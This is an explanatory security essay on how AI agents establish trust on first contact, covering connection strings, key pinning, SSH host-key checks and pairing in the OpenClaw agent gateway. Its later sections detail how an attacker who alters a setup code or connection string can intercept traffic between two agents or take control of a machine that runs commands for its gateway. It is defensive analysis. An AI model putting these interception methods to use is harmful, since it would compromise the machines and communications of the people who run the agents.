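# Trust on first use when AI agents connect: fingerprint checks, signed invitations and expiring tokens

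## Keys, fingerprints and the first connection between two agents

Trust on first use is a rule for accepting cryptographic keys. A program that follows it accepts and stores whatever key the other party offers at first contact, without independent proof of whose key it is, and flags a problem only if a different key appears later. System administrators have relied on this rule for decades when logging in to remote servers with SSH, and AI agents now rely on it too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model inside a software loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again.

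Two people often connect their agents by copying a piece of text, called a connection string, from one to the other. A person may also use a connection string to attach a machine to a gateway, the program that controls an agent. The string usually holds an address, a public key or a shortened form of one, and a secret token. The receiving side stores the key and trusts it from then on, so anyone who can change the string in transit can substitute their own key.

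### Keys, fingerprints and tokens

Each agent holds two mathematically related keys: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to anyone who asks. Only the holder of the private key can read what others encrypt with the public key. The agent also uses its private key to make digital signatures, which are values computed from a message that anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. According to the *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards agency, a signature does not hide the message or prevent someone from resending an old signed message.

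Public keys come in several formats, some of them hundreds of characters long, so people and programs often use a key's fingerprint, which is a hash of the key. A hash function turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length, and a good one makes it infeasible to find an input that produces a value chosen beforehand. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint has 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, and an attacker would need about 2^256 tries on average to find a second key with the same fingerprint. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses this hash as the agent's identifier, so nobody can freely choose an identifier. Its simulation shortens the hash to 64 bits, which reduces the work to about 2^64 tries; a real deployment would keep the full length. Pinning a key means storing it, or its fingerprint, and accepting only that key from the same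 party in later connections.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use, without proving possession of a key. The *wire threat model* for slancha-wire covers what happens when such a token leaks. The program carries messages between two operators' agents through a relay, a third-party server with a mailbox for each agent. A bearer token opens the mailbox, and the sender's private key signs every message. A thief who copies the tokens can read the stored messages, which this version leaves unencrypted, and fill the mailboxes with junk, but needs an agent's private key to forge a message from it.

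### A working key in the wrong hands

All of this assumes that Bob's agent already has the public key of Alice's agent. If it doesn't, an attacker named Mallory can act as a man-in-the-middle. When Bob's agent tries to connect, Mallory answers and offers a different public key, and Bob's agent encrypts everything to that key. Mallory decrypts the messages, reads or changes them, and passes them to Alice's agent over a second connection, posing as Bob's agent. Both connections are strongly encrypted, and every signature matches the key that the receiving side holds, but this doesn't protect the messages because each agent is using Mallory's key in place of the other's.

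Nguyen and Husain found the same gap when they simulated attacks between organisations. In one attack, the intruder presented a certificate (a signed statement that a key belongs to a named party) from an authority that none of the organisations accepted. When the system checked only that the sender held the private key, it stopped 56 per cent of the attempts. The intruder's key was real, so it passed this check, and the attempts that failed presumably did so because the language model refused the request, as happened in other undefended runs. When the system also verified that an accepted authority had signed the certificate, it stopped every attempt.

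It is safer to assume that someone can interfere with the connection. Unless its guidelines state otherwise, NIST assumes that networks are open to eavesdropping and impersonation at any point between the parties. On a second connection, Bob's agent can compare the key it receives with the one it pinned, but at first contact it has no earlier key to check against.

### The bet on the first contact

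*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, defines trust on first use as accepting and storing a key that comes with an asserted identity, without authenticating the assertion. Engineers also call it a leap of faith. The stored key protects later connections against a man-in-the-middle, provided no attacker is present at the first contact. Otherwise, the agent stores the attacker's key and will mistake the genuine key for an intruder's when it finally appears.

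Dukhovni argues that when a protocol refuses to connect without full authentication, operators who have trouble connecting switch the protection off, and everything is then sent unencrypted. Accepting an unproven key at least keeps the traffic encrypted, which defeats an attacker who only listens. To read the traffic, an attacker has to actively interfere with the connection, and doing that to everybody all the time is likely to attract notice.

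Pinning makes software much less likely to accept an attacker's key. Suppose an attacker is present on any one connection with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. Over a thousand connections, software that accepts any key every time has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, of connecting to the attacker at least once. If it instead pins the first key and refuses all others, it can accept the attacker's key only if the attacker was present on the first connection, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent.

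That calculation assumes that attacks come at random, however. Someone who wants to get between two particular agents will choose the moment, and a connection string in a chat reveals that the first contact is about to happen. Dukhovni's argument is for connections that would otherwise have no protection, and it expressly excludes many applications as too sensitive for this approach. An agent that can run commands on its owner's machine is arguably one of them.

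### Why agents lack a shared authority

Browsers don't have to trust a website's key on first use. The website presents a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, stating that the key belongs to the site's domain name. The browser checks the signature against authority keys that came with the browser or the operating system. These built-in keys are trust anchors, which NIST defines as keys that are trusted because a manufacturer built them in or somebody delivered them securely by a separate route, not because another party vouches for them.

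In 2014 Dukhovni listed the cost and bother of certificates as one reason much of the internet went without them. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, has since solved that problem for websites, and Reid and colleagues call it the closest model for what agents need. They find that no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists, and that no single party has both the standing to set one up and a way to pay for it.

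The gap is widest for self-hosted agents, which people run on their own laptops and servers. A commercial platform can issue identities to the agents it runs, but as Reid and colleagues point out, it has no incentive to do so for agents it does not control. A home laptop often has no domain name, so it cannot get an ordinary web certificate. Even with a domain name, the certificate would show only that the key goes with the name, and Bob would still have to know that the name is Alice's.

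Alice and Bob may not share a system of accounts that could replace certificates, either. Nguyen and Husain examined seven frameworks and protocols for building agents, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, and found that none gives an agent an identity that another organisation could verify. Even within organisations, according to figures collected in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9 per cent treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys and the rest on credentials meant for people. Where agents share a platform, an account may reveal little about its owner. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

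Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of its abilities, address and origin. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) classes these cards as self-claims and notes that somebody has to vouch for them. Storing the cards in a blockchain registry creates a useful, lasting public record of what each agent claimed, but does not make the claims accurate.

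*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), still a draft in July 2026, proposes a certificate format for agents, but agents would still need someone to issue the certificates. Nguyen and Husain propose that each organisation run its own certificate authority and accept certificates from its partners' authorities, with no common root above them. This is less useful to two people running agents on their own laptops than to organisations that have already exchanged authority keys, and that exchange is itself a first contact.

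### Alice, Bob and Mallory

Alice and Bob are two such people. Each runs an agent on a machine at home, and they want the agents to work together. Alice's agent produces a string with three parts, here with invented values:

`203.0.113.7:8443 | sha256:7c1e…a94f | token:5Qm8…Zr2`

Alice's agent sends Bob's agent a string through a chat service. The string has three parts: the network address at which Alice's agent listens, the fingerprint of its public key, and a handoff token, which is a short-lived secret that lets a newcomer enrol and is then replaced by a lasting credential. Bob's agent connects to the address, where the machine that answers presents a public key and proves that it holds the matching private key. Bob's agent hashes the public key and pins it if the result matches the fingerprint in the string. It then presents the token together with its own public key. Alice's agent checks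 that it issued the token, then pins Bob's key.

This time Bob's agent had a fingerprint to compare against, but it arrived in a chat message, and nothing proved that the message was unchanged since Alice's agent sent it. Bob's agent therefore had to trust the chat service without proof, instead of the network. If the chat had delivered the fingerprint securely, the fingerprint would have met NIST's definition of a trust anchor, and Bob would not have had to rely on luck.

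OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, follows this pattern closely. Its gateway can take control of other devices, called nodes. According to OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, the owner copies a command containing a single link to the new device. The link carries the gateway's address, a single-use token that expires after ten minutes and, if the gateway itself serves a suitable certificate, a pin for that certificate. For phones, OpenClaw offers first-time pairing entirely through the chat service Telegram, where a bot sends the setup code in a separate message to make it easy to copy.

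Mallory may have any of three abilities, and it pays to keep them apart because a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

The easiest ability for an attacker to get is reading the string. The chat company's staff may be able to read it, as may anyone who gets into Alice's or Bob's account. A security advisory for OpenClaw, reproduced in Vulners' *Pairing setup codes exposed long-lived shared gateway credentials*, lists chat history, logs, screenshots and copied QR codes as places from which an attacker could recover a setup code. The address and fingerprint don't need to be secret, but the token does, because anyone who presents it in time can enrol as Bob.

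Mallory has to alter the string before it reaches Bob's agent. Someone who finds a screenshot the next day is too late. A hostile chat service could do it, and so could a compromised bot that forwards the message or malware that rewrites what Bob copies and pastes. Mallory can then change both the address and the fingerprint to match Mallory's machine.

Mallory's remaining ability is to sit on the network path between the two agents and intercept, delay or redirect their traffic, without having seen the chat. Whoever runs the wireless network in Bob's café can do this, and so can the operator of a relay, which is why the slancha-wire design assumes that "nobody trusts the relay or the network". If the string contained a fingerprint and reached Bob's agent unaltered, the agent can detect a substituted key by checking it against the fingerprint. If the string held only an address and a token,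 the agent has no fingerprint to check, and Mallory can offer a false key unless the agent has another way to authenticate it.

Mallory's gain depends on what a connected peer may do. In slancha-wire, a peer can both post messages to the other side's mailbox and read what is stored there, because this version uses one token for both. The recipient's agent may well take the messages as instructions, and the recipient cannot tell whether a person or an agent wrote them, because the same key signs both. OpenClaw nodes put more at risk. There, the machine where somebody pasted the string receives the commands. A pairing link made by an administrator approves the device together with the commands it declares at first, which can include running system commands and listing the contents of folders. The device also has its own control over which commands it executes, but by default OpenClaw sets this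 to full access without asking.

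## How SSH handles a server's key on first connection

SSH (Secure Shell) is a protocol for logging in to a remote computer and running commands on it over an untrusted network. When a user connects to a server for the first time, the client (the program on the user's side) has nothing to compare the server's key with. Bob's agent is in much the same position when the connection string holds only an address. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) cites a count of nearly 21 million SSH services on the internet in May 2022. Many of them run OpenSSH, a free client and server from the OpenBSD project.

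### The first connection

When an OpenSSH server starts for the first time, it generates several key pairs of different types, called host keys. No outside authority is involved. Suppose Alice has set up such a server and Bob connects to it from a laptop.

The client and server begin with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side picks a random secret, sends the other a value derived from it, and combines its own secret with the value it receives. Both arrive at the same session key, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the two values. As SSH Communications Security's *Server Authentication with Public Keys* explains, the server also sends its public host key during this exchange and authenticates itself with a signature. The signature covers a hash of the exchange, including the random values, so it is valid only for this session. The client checks the signature with the host key it has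 just received.

The server has to sign with its private key, so an attacker who has only the server's public key cannot pose as the server by presenting it. Passing on a signature from the real server doesn't work either. The attacker has to run one session with the client and another with the server, and the random data in the two sessions differ (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006, *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*), so a signature from one fails in the other. But the attacker can present a different key and sign with that, because SSH itself checks only that the server has the private key matching the public key it presents, according to the programmers' tutorial *Verify the server key*.

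To check whose key it is, the client searches `known_hosts`, a file in the user's home directory that lists host names with their public keys. According to IBM's *Host key checking*, the client also searches a second file that applies to everyone on the machine. It looks for the name as the user typed it, so a server the user has only reached under another name counts as new.

If the name has no entry, OpenSSH warns that it can't establish the host's authenticity. It shows the key's type and SHA-256 fingerprint, written as 43 letters, digits and symbols, and asks whether to continue. Bob can answer yes or no. If he already has the right fingerprint from somewhere else, he can paste it in instead, and the client compares the two.

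If Bob types "yes", the client adds the key to `known_hosts` and continues to the login. Whoever holds the accepted key then receives everything Bob sends. If Bob logs in with a password, Mallory can read it, and Neef and Wisiol mention freely available server software that collects passwords this way. If Bob logs in with a key, the client signs data specific to this session, so Mallory cannot reuse the signature on the real server, but Mallory can still pose as the server and record what Bob types. A smaller leak is that the OpenSSH client sends the user's public keys to the server, so someone who has seen those keys elsewhere can identify the user.

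Like Bob's password, the handoff token in a connection string goes to whichever machine holds the key that the newcomer has just accepted.

### A later connection with a changed key

The next time Bob connects, the client finds the entry and compares the keys. If they match, it connects without asking Bob about the key. If they differ, OpenSSH prints a large warning that the host's identification has changed. Someone could be eavesdropping at that moment, or the host key may simply have changed. The warning includes the new fingerprint and the line of the file that holds the old key. With the default settings, OpenSSH refuses to connect.

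The client cannot distinguish an attack from an administrator replacing the key, because the signature is valid in both cases. Ylonen and Lonvick recommend that the warning give the user enough information to make an informed decision, but that decision depends on whether Alice changed the key, which the user would have to learn from her.

To connect again, Bob has to correct the entry or delete it. Deleting it takes a few seconds. The client then treats the server as new, shows the milder first-contact question and stores whatever key Bob accepts. Planned key replacements can avoid this, because a server can announce its new keys over a connection authenticated with the old one. *Host key update mechanism for SSH* (Miller, 2026) proposes to standardise this mechanism.

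Attackers could once avoid the large warning. *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) describes ssharpd, a tool from the time when SSH had two versions in use, each with its own host keys. The tool intercepted a connection and announced the version that the client had not been using with that server. The client had no stored key for that version, so it showed the question for new keys. OpenSSH now implements only version 2, and changing the key type doesn't avoid the warning either. Neef and Wisiol reproduce a warning in which the stored key is Ed25519 and the offered key is ECDSA.

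### The standard's defence of an unchecked key

The working group that standardised SSH knowingly accepted the weakness. Ylonen and Lonvick describe two ways for a client to know a host key in advance. It can keep a local database of names and keys, which needs no central organisation but becomes a burden to maintain. Or it can trust a certification authority that signs host keys. Ideally, the client then stores only one key, but every server needs a certificate, and much depends on the authority. Because both methods take preparation, the protocol also lets a client skip the check on the first connection.

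The group defended this option on practical grounds. No key infrastructure was in wide use on the internet, and the alternatives were telnet and rlogin, older login programs without SSH's protection. The group regarded ease of use as critical, since "no improvement in security is gained if the new solutions are not used". It therefore believed that the option made the internet as a whole safer, even though it made the protocol less safe wherever people used it. Eight years later, Dukhovni made much the same case for encrypting without authentication.

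Ylonen and Lonvick warn against accepting a server's key unchecked. They say clients should not normally allow this by default, and all clients should offer a setting that refuses any key they cannot verify. Using SSH without a reliable link between host and key is "inherently insecure", they write, though it may be necessary where security isn't critical. Yet they also suggest, as one possible strategy for checking keys as well as one can, that a client accept the first key unchecked, save it and compare it on later connections. This is consistent with their warnings because they present it as a stopgap until a public key infrastructure emerges, but twenty years later the client still prompts the user to decide whether to accept an unverified key.

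The argument was good against telnet, but it is weaker for two agents whose owners already have to pass a string between them. An SSH user may type a server's name from memory and would have to look up the fingerprint separately. Bob pastes the whole string anyway, so including a 64-character fingerprint adds no work for him.

### Four settings for unknown and changed keys

OpenSSH's `StrictHostKeyChecking` option lets users set how strictly the client checks a server's key. OpenBSD's *ssh_config*, the manual for the client's settings, lists four behaviours for this option.

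| Setting | Unknown key | Changed key |
|---|---|---|
| `ask` (the default) | Shows the fingerprint and stores the key if the user confirms | Refuses to connect |
| `accept-new` | Stores the key without asking | Refuses to connect |
| `yes` | Refuses to connect until the user adds the key by hand | Refuses to connect |
| `no` or `off` | Stores the key without asking | Connects, with some restrictions |

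The `accept-new` setting is trust on first use in its pure form. The default, `ask`, gives a person the chance to check the fingerprint, but someone who always types "yes" gets the same result as with `accept-new`. With the `yes` setting, the client never trusts a key on first use. OpenBSD describes this as the maximum protection against man-in-the-middle attacks, but says it can annoy people who often connect to new hosts or whose administrators neglect the shared list of keys.

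The restrictions under `no` mainly protect passwords. IBM notes that the client disables password logins when a host's key has changed, and the output in Neef and Wisiol's paper shows that it also disables keyboard-interactive logins, in which the server prompts the user for answers. Key-based logins are not listed as disabled, and scripts usually use them, so a script with this setting could continue after the warning, send its files to Mallory's machine and run its commands there.

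The `ask` setting also needs somebody at the keyboard to answer its question, so whoever sets up an unattended program has to choose another setting. Both `accept-new` and `no` accept an unknown key without asking, but only `accept-new` refuses to connect if a known server's key has changed. With `accept-new`, a legitimate key change therefore also stops the program until somebody deals with it.

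### Whether users check the fingerprint

The abstract of Gutmann's article on whether users verify SSH keys is one word, "No". Gutmann had planned to run an experiment with fuzzy fingerprints. An attacker creates one by generating keys until a key's fingerprint looks enough like the real one to fool anyone who only glances at it. The attacker's keys have to work but don't have to be secure, so generating each one takes little more than an addition, and the speed of the search depends on the hashing. In Gutmann's example, the real and false fingerprints have 32 hexadecimal digits each and share the first six and the last two. Matching those eight digits takes about 2^32 (4 billion) attempts.

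For the test, Gutmann approached two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. To get a base rate, Gutmann first asked the IT support staff how many users had called or emailed over the past several years to verify a changed server key. The staff could not remember or find a record of a single case. Gutmann dropped the experiment because a lookalike fingerprint could not reduce that rate below zero.

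This evidence is weak because it rests on what support staff remembered and had on file, and nobody observed the users. Support staff would not have known about anyone who compared the fingerprint with an internal web page or asked a colleague. The evidence is also old, and later statements don't necessarily add to it. When Neef and Wisiol write that users may accept fraudulent keys, they cite Gutmann's article and call the evidence anecdotal.

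Still, Gutmann asked about changed keys, which trigger the client's strongest warning. If none of several thousand users called support even then, it is hard to believe that many of them checked the key on first connection, when the prompt is milder. The answer also bears on how well that warning works. Users who had connected before should have seen it whenever a key changed, and they evidently resumed work without asking the people who ran the server. Most of them presumably deleted the old key and accepted the new one.

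### Ways to know the key beforehand

Ylonen and Lonvick encourage administrators to publish fingerprints through a channel that doesn't depend on the host key, such as the telephone, a secured web page or paper. *Why aren't we using SSH for everything?* (Arcieri, 2015), a thread on a cryptography mailing list, includes the routine of one user who does check fingerprints. This user reads them directly from machines installed by hand, contacts the administrators of remote machines (CERN's, for instance), and gets GitHub's from its https website. The check is only as reliable as the channel that delivered the fingerprint. GitHub's page, for example, relies on the web's certificate authorities.

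An organisation can spare its users this work by installing the keys beforehand in each machine's system-wide `known_hosts` file. Combined with the setting `yes`, this removes the first-contact question, but somebody has to update every laptop whenever a server is added or replaced. With 50 servers and 200 laptops, there are 10,000 entries to keep correct.

Host certificates reduce the number to 200, one per laptop. The organisation creates a signing key, which acts as a small certificate authority, and signs each server's host key with it. Ts'o (2015), in another message in the thread *Why aren’t we using SSH for everything?*, admits to not verifying fingerprints at all and gives the command that replaces those checks. The command signs the server's public key, lists the names people may use to reach the server, sets the certificate to expire after 52 weeks and gives it a serial number.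 The server then needs one line in its configuration to present the certificate.

On the laptop, a single entry in `known_hosts` holds the authority's public key. The client checks the certificate's signature, name and dates, and connects without prompting the user if all three pass. A certificate can also cover a pattern of names. OpenSSH 10.3, released in April 2026, made these wildcards work consistently in host certificates.

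However, anyone who steals the signing key can impersonate every server in the organisation. Each laptop must also first receive the authority's genuine public key. A company can install it while preparing the laptop for an employee, but Alice and Bob have no equivalent setup step.

### Fingerprints in the domain name system

A domain's owner can also publish the fingerprint of a server's key in DNS, the directory that translates domain names into network addresses. The fingerprint goes in an SSHFP record, which has three fields: a number for the key type, a number for the hash function, and the fingerprint itself. For example, a record that begins with 4 and 2 holds the SHA-256 fingerprint of an Ed25519 key. The client looks up the record and compares its fingerprint with that of the key the server presents.

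The OpenSSH option `VerifyHostKeyDNS`, which is off by default, controls whether the client looks up the server's key fingerprint in DNS. With `ask`, the client reports whether the fingerprint matched and leaves the decision about a new key to `StrictHostKeyChecking`. With `yes`, it accepts a matching key without asking the user, provided that the DNS answer was secure.

Ordinary DNS answers carry no signature. If Mallory runs the network in Bob's café, she can redirect the connection to another machine and answer the DNS query with that machine's fingerprint, so the comparison succeeds. DNSSEC prevents this by signing DNS records in a chain that leads up to a key for the DNS root. The SSHFP standard therefore allows a client to rely on a record only if it arrived with DNSSEC or over another secure channel.

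Even then, the client usually leaves the verification to a resolver, a server that looks up names, and the resolver reports success by setting a single bit in its answer. Neef and Wisiol note that this assumes a trusted network between client and resolver, which a laptop using the café's own resolver doesn't have.

Neef and Wisiol measured how many domains use SSHFP. They queried a list of a million popular domains, and then the domain names in certificates issued over 26 days in December 2021 and January 2022. Wherever they found SSHFP records, they connected to the SSH server and compared its key fingerprints with those in the records.

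| | Popular domains | Names with new certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Names examined | 953,147 | 136.5 million |
| Names with SSHFP records | 105 | 17,672 |
| Names where an SSH server answered | 72 | 11,524 |
| Names with at least one matching fingerprint | 63 | 10,378 |
| Names with a match and DNSSEC | 28 | 3,896 |

About one name in 10,000 had any SSHFP records. Where a fingerprint matched, DNSSEC protected it in 44 per cent of cases among the popular domains and 38 per cent in the larger group. The other domains published correct fingerprints, but a client following the standard cannot rely on them without DNSSEC.

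The share among actual SSH servers must be higher than one in 10,000, since many domains have no SSH server that outsiders could log in to. The scan also covered only the usual port and IPv4, the older type of internet address. But even if the share were a hundred times higher, it would be only 1 per cent, nearly twenty years after OpenSSH began to support SSHFP. Neef and Wisiol suggest that administrators may not know about the records, may not care to prove a server's identity, or may find DNSSEC too difficult, but they leave it to later research to determine which.

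OpenSSH announced with version 10.1 that a future release would ignore SSHFP records made with SHA-1, an older hash function with known weaknesses. These made up 38 per cent of the distinct records in the larger group. Domains that also publish SHA-256 fingerprints will not be affected.

### A flaw that skipped the check

In February 2025, the security company Qualys (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-26465, a flaw in the OpenSSH client that let an attacker bypass the host-key check entirely, even for servers whose keys the user had stored years before. It affected clients with `VerifyHostKeyDNS`, an option that adds an extra host-key check, set to `yes` or `ask`. The attack worked whether or not the server had an SSHFP record and required no action from the user. The flaw had been in the code since December 2014. Most users were safe because the option is off by default, but the FreeBSD operating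 system had it on by default from September 2013 to March 2023.

The cause was a misread error code. When the DNS option is on, the client copies the server's key before checking it. If the copy fails, the function returns an error code without checking the key. The calling code treated only −1 as a failure, but running out of memory produces −2, so the client continued as if the key had passed.

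An attacker had to make the client run out of memory at exactly that point. Qualys did this with an oversized host key, up to about 256 kilobytes, and a second flaw introduced in August 2023. This flaw let a server send the client any number of 16-byte pings during the key exchange, and for each one the client set aside 256 bytes for a reply it could not send yet. The client in Qualys's demonstration was limited to 256 megabytes of memory, which about a million pings, or 16 megabytes of traffic, would fill. Once the exchange is over, the client frees the memory and the session with the false server runs normally. FreeBSD had changed its default five months before the ping flaw appeared, so this method mainly threatened people who had kept or chosen the DNS option themselves.

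OpenSSH 9.9p2 fixed both flaws, as SC Media's *OpenSSH flaws could enable man-in-the-middle attacks, denial of service* reported. Qualys had found the faulty error handling by reading the code by hand, after an automated search for a similar mistake turned up 13 real but minor cases. Such searches have since become much easier. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* for version 10.6p2, from November 2026, mention a large number of security bug reports, many of them from AI models. Researchers have repeatedly found the same bugs independently, so the developers expect that attackers can find them too and now publish fixes more often.

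Qualys also tried the impersonation without exhausting the client's memory. The client had the real server's key on file, so it detected that the key had changed and broke off the connection. If it had never connected to that server before, it would have had no stored key to compare, and with the default settings the attacker would have succeeded if the user typed "yes".

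## What happens when the connection string is altered

Unlike an SSH client connecting to a new server, Bob's agent can check the key against the fingerprint in Alice's string, so Mallory has to change the string before she can substitute her own key. What she can do then depends on which parts she changes and whether she can also interfere with the network.

### Changing one part of the string

Suppose Mallory can edit the chat message but has no access to the network between the two agents. She replaces the address `203.0.113.7:8443` with her own machine's address and leaves the rest unchanged, so Bob's agent connects to her machine. If the machine offers Mallory's public key, the hash doesn't match. If it offers a copy of Alice's public key, the hash matches, but the machine can't prove that it holds the private key. In both cases Bob's agent disconnects before sending the token.

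Mallory's machine could instead pass all the traffic on to Alice's real address. Alice's agent then supplies the proof itself, and the traffic is encrypted end to end between the two agents. Mallory can see when they communicate and roughly how much, and she can cut the connection, but she can't read or change their messages.

If Mallory replaces only the fingerprint, Bob's agent connects to Alice's machine, receives the genuine key and rejects it. To prevent this, Mallory has to be on the network path so that she can answer at Alice's address. If she can do this, she may prefer to leave the address unchanged, because Bob might recognise it and feel reassured. But the attack then works only where she controls the path. When Bob takes his laptop home, his agent reaches Alice's real machine, finds a key that differs from the pinned one and refuses to connect.

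If only the token is changed, Alice's agent rejects Bob. Accidental changes are also harmless. If a language model drops a character from the fingerprint while copying the string, the connection fails instead of reaching the wrong peer.

### Changing the address and the fingerprint together

Mallory's attack works much better if she replaces both the address and the fingerprint with her own. She doesn't need to intercept network traffic, because Bob's agent now connects directly to her machine. Her machine presents a public key that matches the altered fingerprint and proves that it holds the private key. Bob's agent pins the key and sends the token along with its own public key. Mallory's machine accepts the token, as it would accept any token, and reports that Bob has enrolled.

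Every check Bob's agent made has passed. Adding a checksum to the string wouldn't help, because Mallory can recalculate it. A signature helps only if Bob's agent can check it with a key it already trusts.

Alice's agent, however, has received no connection. If Alice asks Bob why he hasn't connected, they will soon work out that something is wrong. Mallory can prevent this by enrolling with Alice in Bob's place. Mallory saw the original token when she altered the string, so her machine connects to Alice's real address and presents that token with a second public key of her own. Alice's agent finds that the token is valid and unused, and pins Mallory's key under Bob's name.

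Both sides now see a successful connection, with Mallory as the man-in-the-middle. The single-use token doesn't stop her, because Bob's copy goes to her machine and Alice's agent receives the token only once. She must enrol before the token expires, but a program can do that in well under a second.

From then on, pinning helps Mallory. Bob's agent has saved her address as well as her key, so it returns to her machine from any network Bob uses, as long as she keeps the machine running. An attacker who fools an SSH user in a café, by contrast, has to intercept every later connection too, or the real server's key will set off the warning.

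### How the risk differs from SSH

In SSH, the server's key arrives over the network connection that Bob is trying to secure, so an attacker on the café's network can fool a user who types "yes" without checking. The agents' fingerprint arrives by a different route, in the connection string, so the same attack fails if the string is authentic.

The attacker's target becomes the route the string takes, which may run from Alice's clipboard through her chat program, the chat company's servers and Bob's chat program to Bob's clipboard. End-to-end encryption in the chat protects the string from the company's servers but not from malware at either end. If malware swaps the string on Alice's clipboard before she pastes it, the encrypted chat delivers the false one.

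SSH users can also be exposed to this kind of attack, because people often copy a server's address from a message, and Mallory could alter it there. Somebody who types the server's name from memory has no string for Mallory to alter. The table shows when Mallory can pose as the other side on first contact.

| What Mallory controls | SSH, name typed from memory | SSH, address copied from a chat | String with address and fingerprint |
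|---|---|---|---|
| The network path only | Yes, if Bob accepts the key unchecked | Yes, if Bob accepts the key unchecked | No |
| The chat only | No | Yes, if Bob accepts the key unchecked | Yes |
| Both | Yes, if Bob accepts the key unchecked | Yes, if Bob accepts the key unchecked | Yes |

The only thing Bob loses by having the fingerprint in the string is SSH's prompt to confirm the key, because his agent finds a match and continues without asking him. This is probably a small loss, since Gutmann's inquiry suggests that few users check the key when prompted.

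### Setup codes and join URLs in OpenClaw

The command `openclaw connect` attaches a machine to an OpenClaw gateway as a node. According to OpenClaw's *Connect*, the command accepts a web link called a join URL, an `oc-pair://` link containing a setup code, or a setup code by itself.

A setup code is a short structured record encoded in base64, which turns data into easily pasted text. It contains the gateway's address and a token, and OpenClaw's codes for phones include any alternative routes to the gateway. A direct setup code, which Bob pastes in full, can also carry the fingerprint of the gateway's certificate. The node decodes the code, pins that fingerprint and accepts the gateway only if its certificate matches. This works even with a self-signed certificate, which the gateway creates itself without a certificate authority.

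Base64 doesn't hide the contents of a setup code or protect them from changes. Anyone can decode the code, put in another address and fingerprint, and encode it again. The node also takes its port, encryption mode and fallback addresses from the code, so Mallory can set those too. Bob is unlikely to notice, because genuine and altered codes both look like random characters.

Mallory can also exploit this without relaying anything. A node carries out commands from its gateway, so she only has to connect Bob's machine to her own gateway.

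A join URL consists of `https://gateway.example/j/` followed by a random code, and it contains no fingerprint. The node fetches the setup data from this URL and relies on certificate authorities to confirm that it has reached `gateway.example`. OpenClaw refuses unencrypted join URLs unless the gateway runs on the same machine. Someone on the café's network would therefore need a false certificate for `gateway.example` to intercept the request.

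Someone who can alter the link doesn't need a certificate for the original domain. Mallory registers her own domain, say `gateway-join.example`, and Let's Encrypt gives her a free, valid certificate because she controls it. She puts that domain in the link, and Bob's machine accepts the certificate, fetches her setup data and connects to her gateway. Bob is slightly more likely to notice than with a setup code, because he can read the domain and may know what it should be.

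When a machine doesn't trust a join URL's certificate, OpenClaw advises using a direct code that includes the fingerprint, which is better than telling the machine to ignore the error. The usual cause is probably harmless, such as a home gateway with a self-signed certificate, but the same error would appear if somebody were intercepting the connection with a false certificate. The advice is sound in that case too, provided the new code reaches Bob unaltered, because its fingerprint won't match the interceptor's certificate.

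A direct code relies more on the chat than a join URL does. With a join URL, the chat only has to deliver the right domain name, because certificate authorities vouch for the domain's key. A direct code carries the key's fingerprint itself, and nobody else vouches for it. An attacker in the chat therefore needs only a gateway and the command that prints setup codes, not a domain or a certificate.

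OpenClaw trusts a pinned certificate more than an ordinary web certificate in at least one situation. When a gateway rejects a client's token, the client may try once more with a token stored from an earlier pairing. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* restricts this retry to gateways on the same machine and to encrypted connections with a pinned certificate, so a valid public certificate isn't enough. Without that rule, a false gateway with a valid public certificate could reject the first token to collect the second. The rule can't help if the pin came from an altered connection string, because Mallory's gateway then has the pinned certificate.

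### What a relaying attacker gains from a gateway

Mallory can also use a genuine setup code to get into Alice's gateway while Bob connects to Mallory's own. Her access depends on how Alice generated the code. According to OpenClaw's *QR*, a phone that pairs over an encrypted connection receives two tokens by default, one of which includes administrative access to the gateway. Alice can withhold administrative access with `--limited`, or choose `--voice-node`, which allows little more than reading and voice functions. No setup code gives the new device permission to change pairings.

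OpenClaw applies the limited setting automatically if the code leads to an unencrypted address on the local network, because an observer could capture the token and use it first. An unencrypted gateway also has no certificate to check against a fingerprint, so Mallory can pose as the gateway on such a network even if Bob receives exactly the code that Alice sent.

When a device connects, it has to sign a random value the gateway has just sent. This stops anyone from reusing an old signature, but it may not stop a relay. In OpenClaw's preferred format, the signature also covers the device's identity, role, permissions, token and platform, but none of the fields OpenClaw lists identifies the gateway or its certificate. So Mallory could apparently take the random value from Alice's gateway, have Bob's device sign it, and pass the signature back. This relay would fail with an SSH signature because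 it covers the particular session.

If the relay works this way, Alice's gateway stores the genuine key of Bob's device, so Alice could check that key with Bob and find nothing wrong while Mallory reads the traffic. Only the pin on Bob's device is false. To detect the attack, Bob has to check the gateway fingerprint stored on his device with Alice.

### Fingerprints from a network announcement

OpenClaw's apps can also find a gateway without a connection string. The gateway announces itself on the local network through Bonjour, a system that lets devices find each other's services. The announcement's text fields include two names for reaching the gateway (`lanHost` and `tailnetDns`), its port (`gatewayPort`) and the fingerprint of its certificate (`gatewayTlsSha256`). Nothing authenticates these fields. The announcement is in effect a connection string without a token, and anyone on the same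 network can broadcast one.

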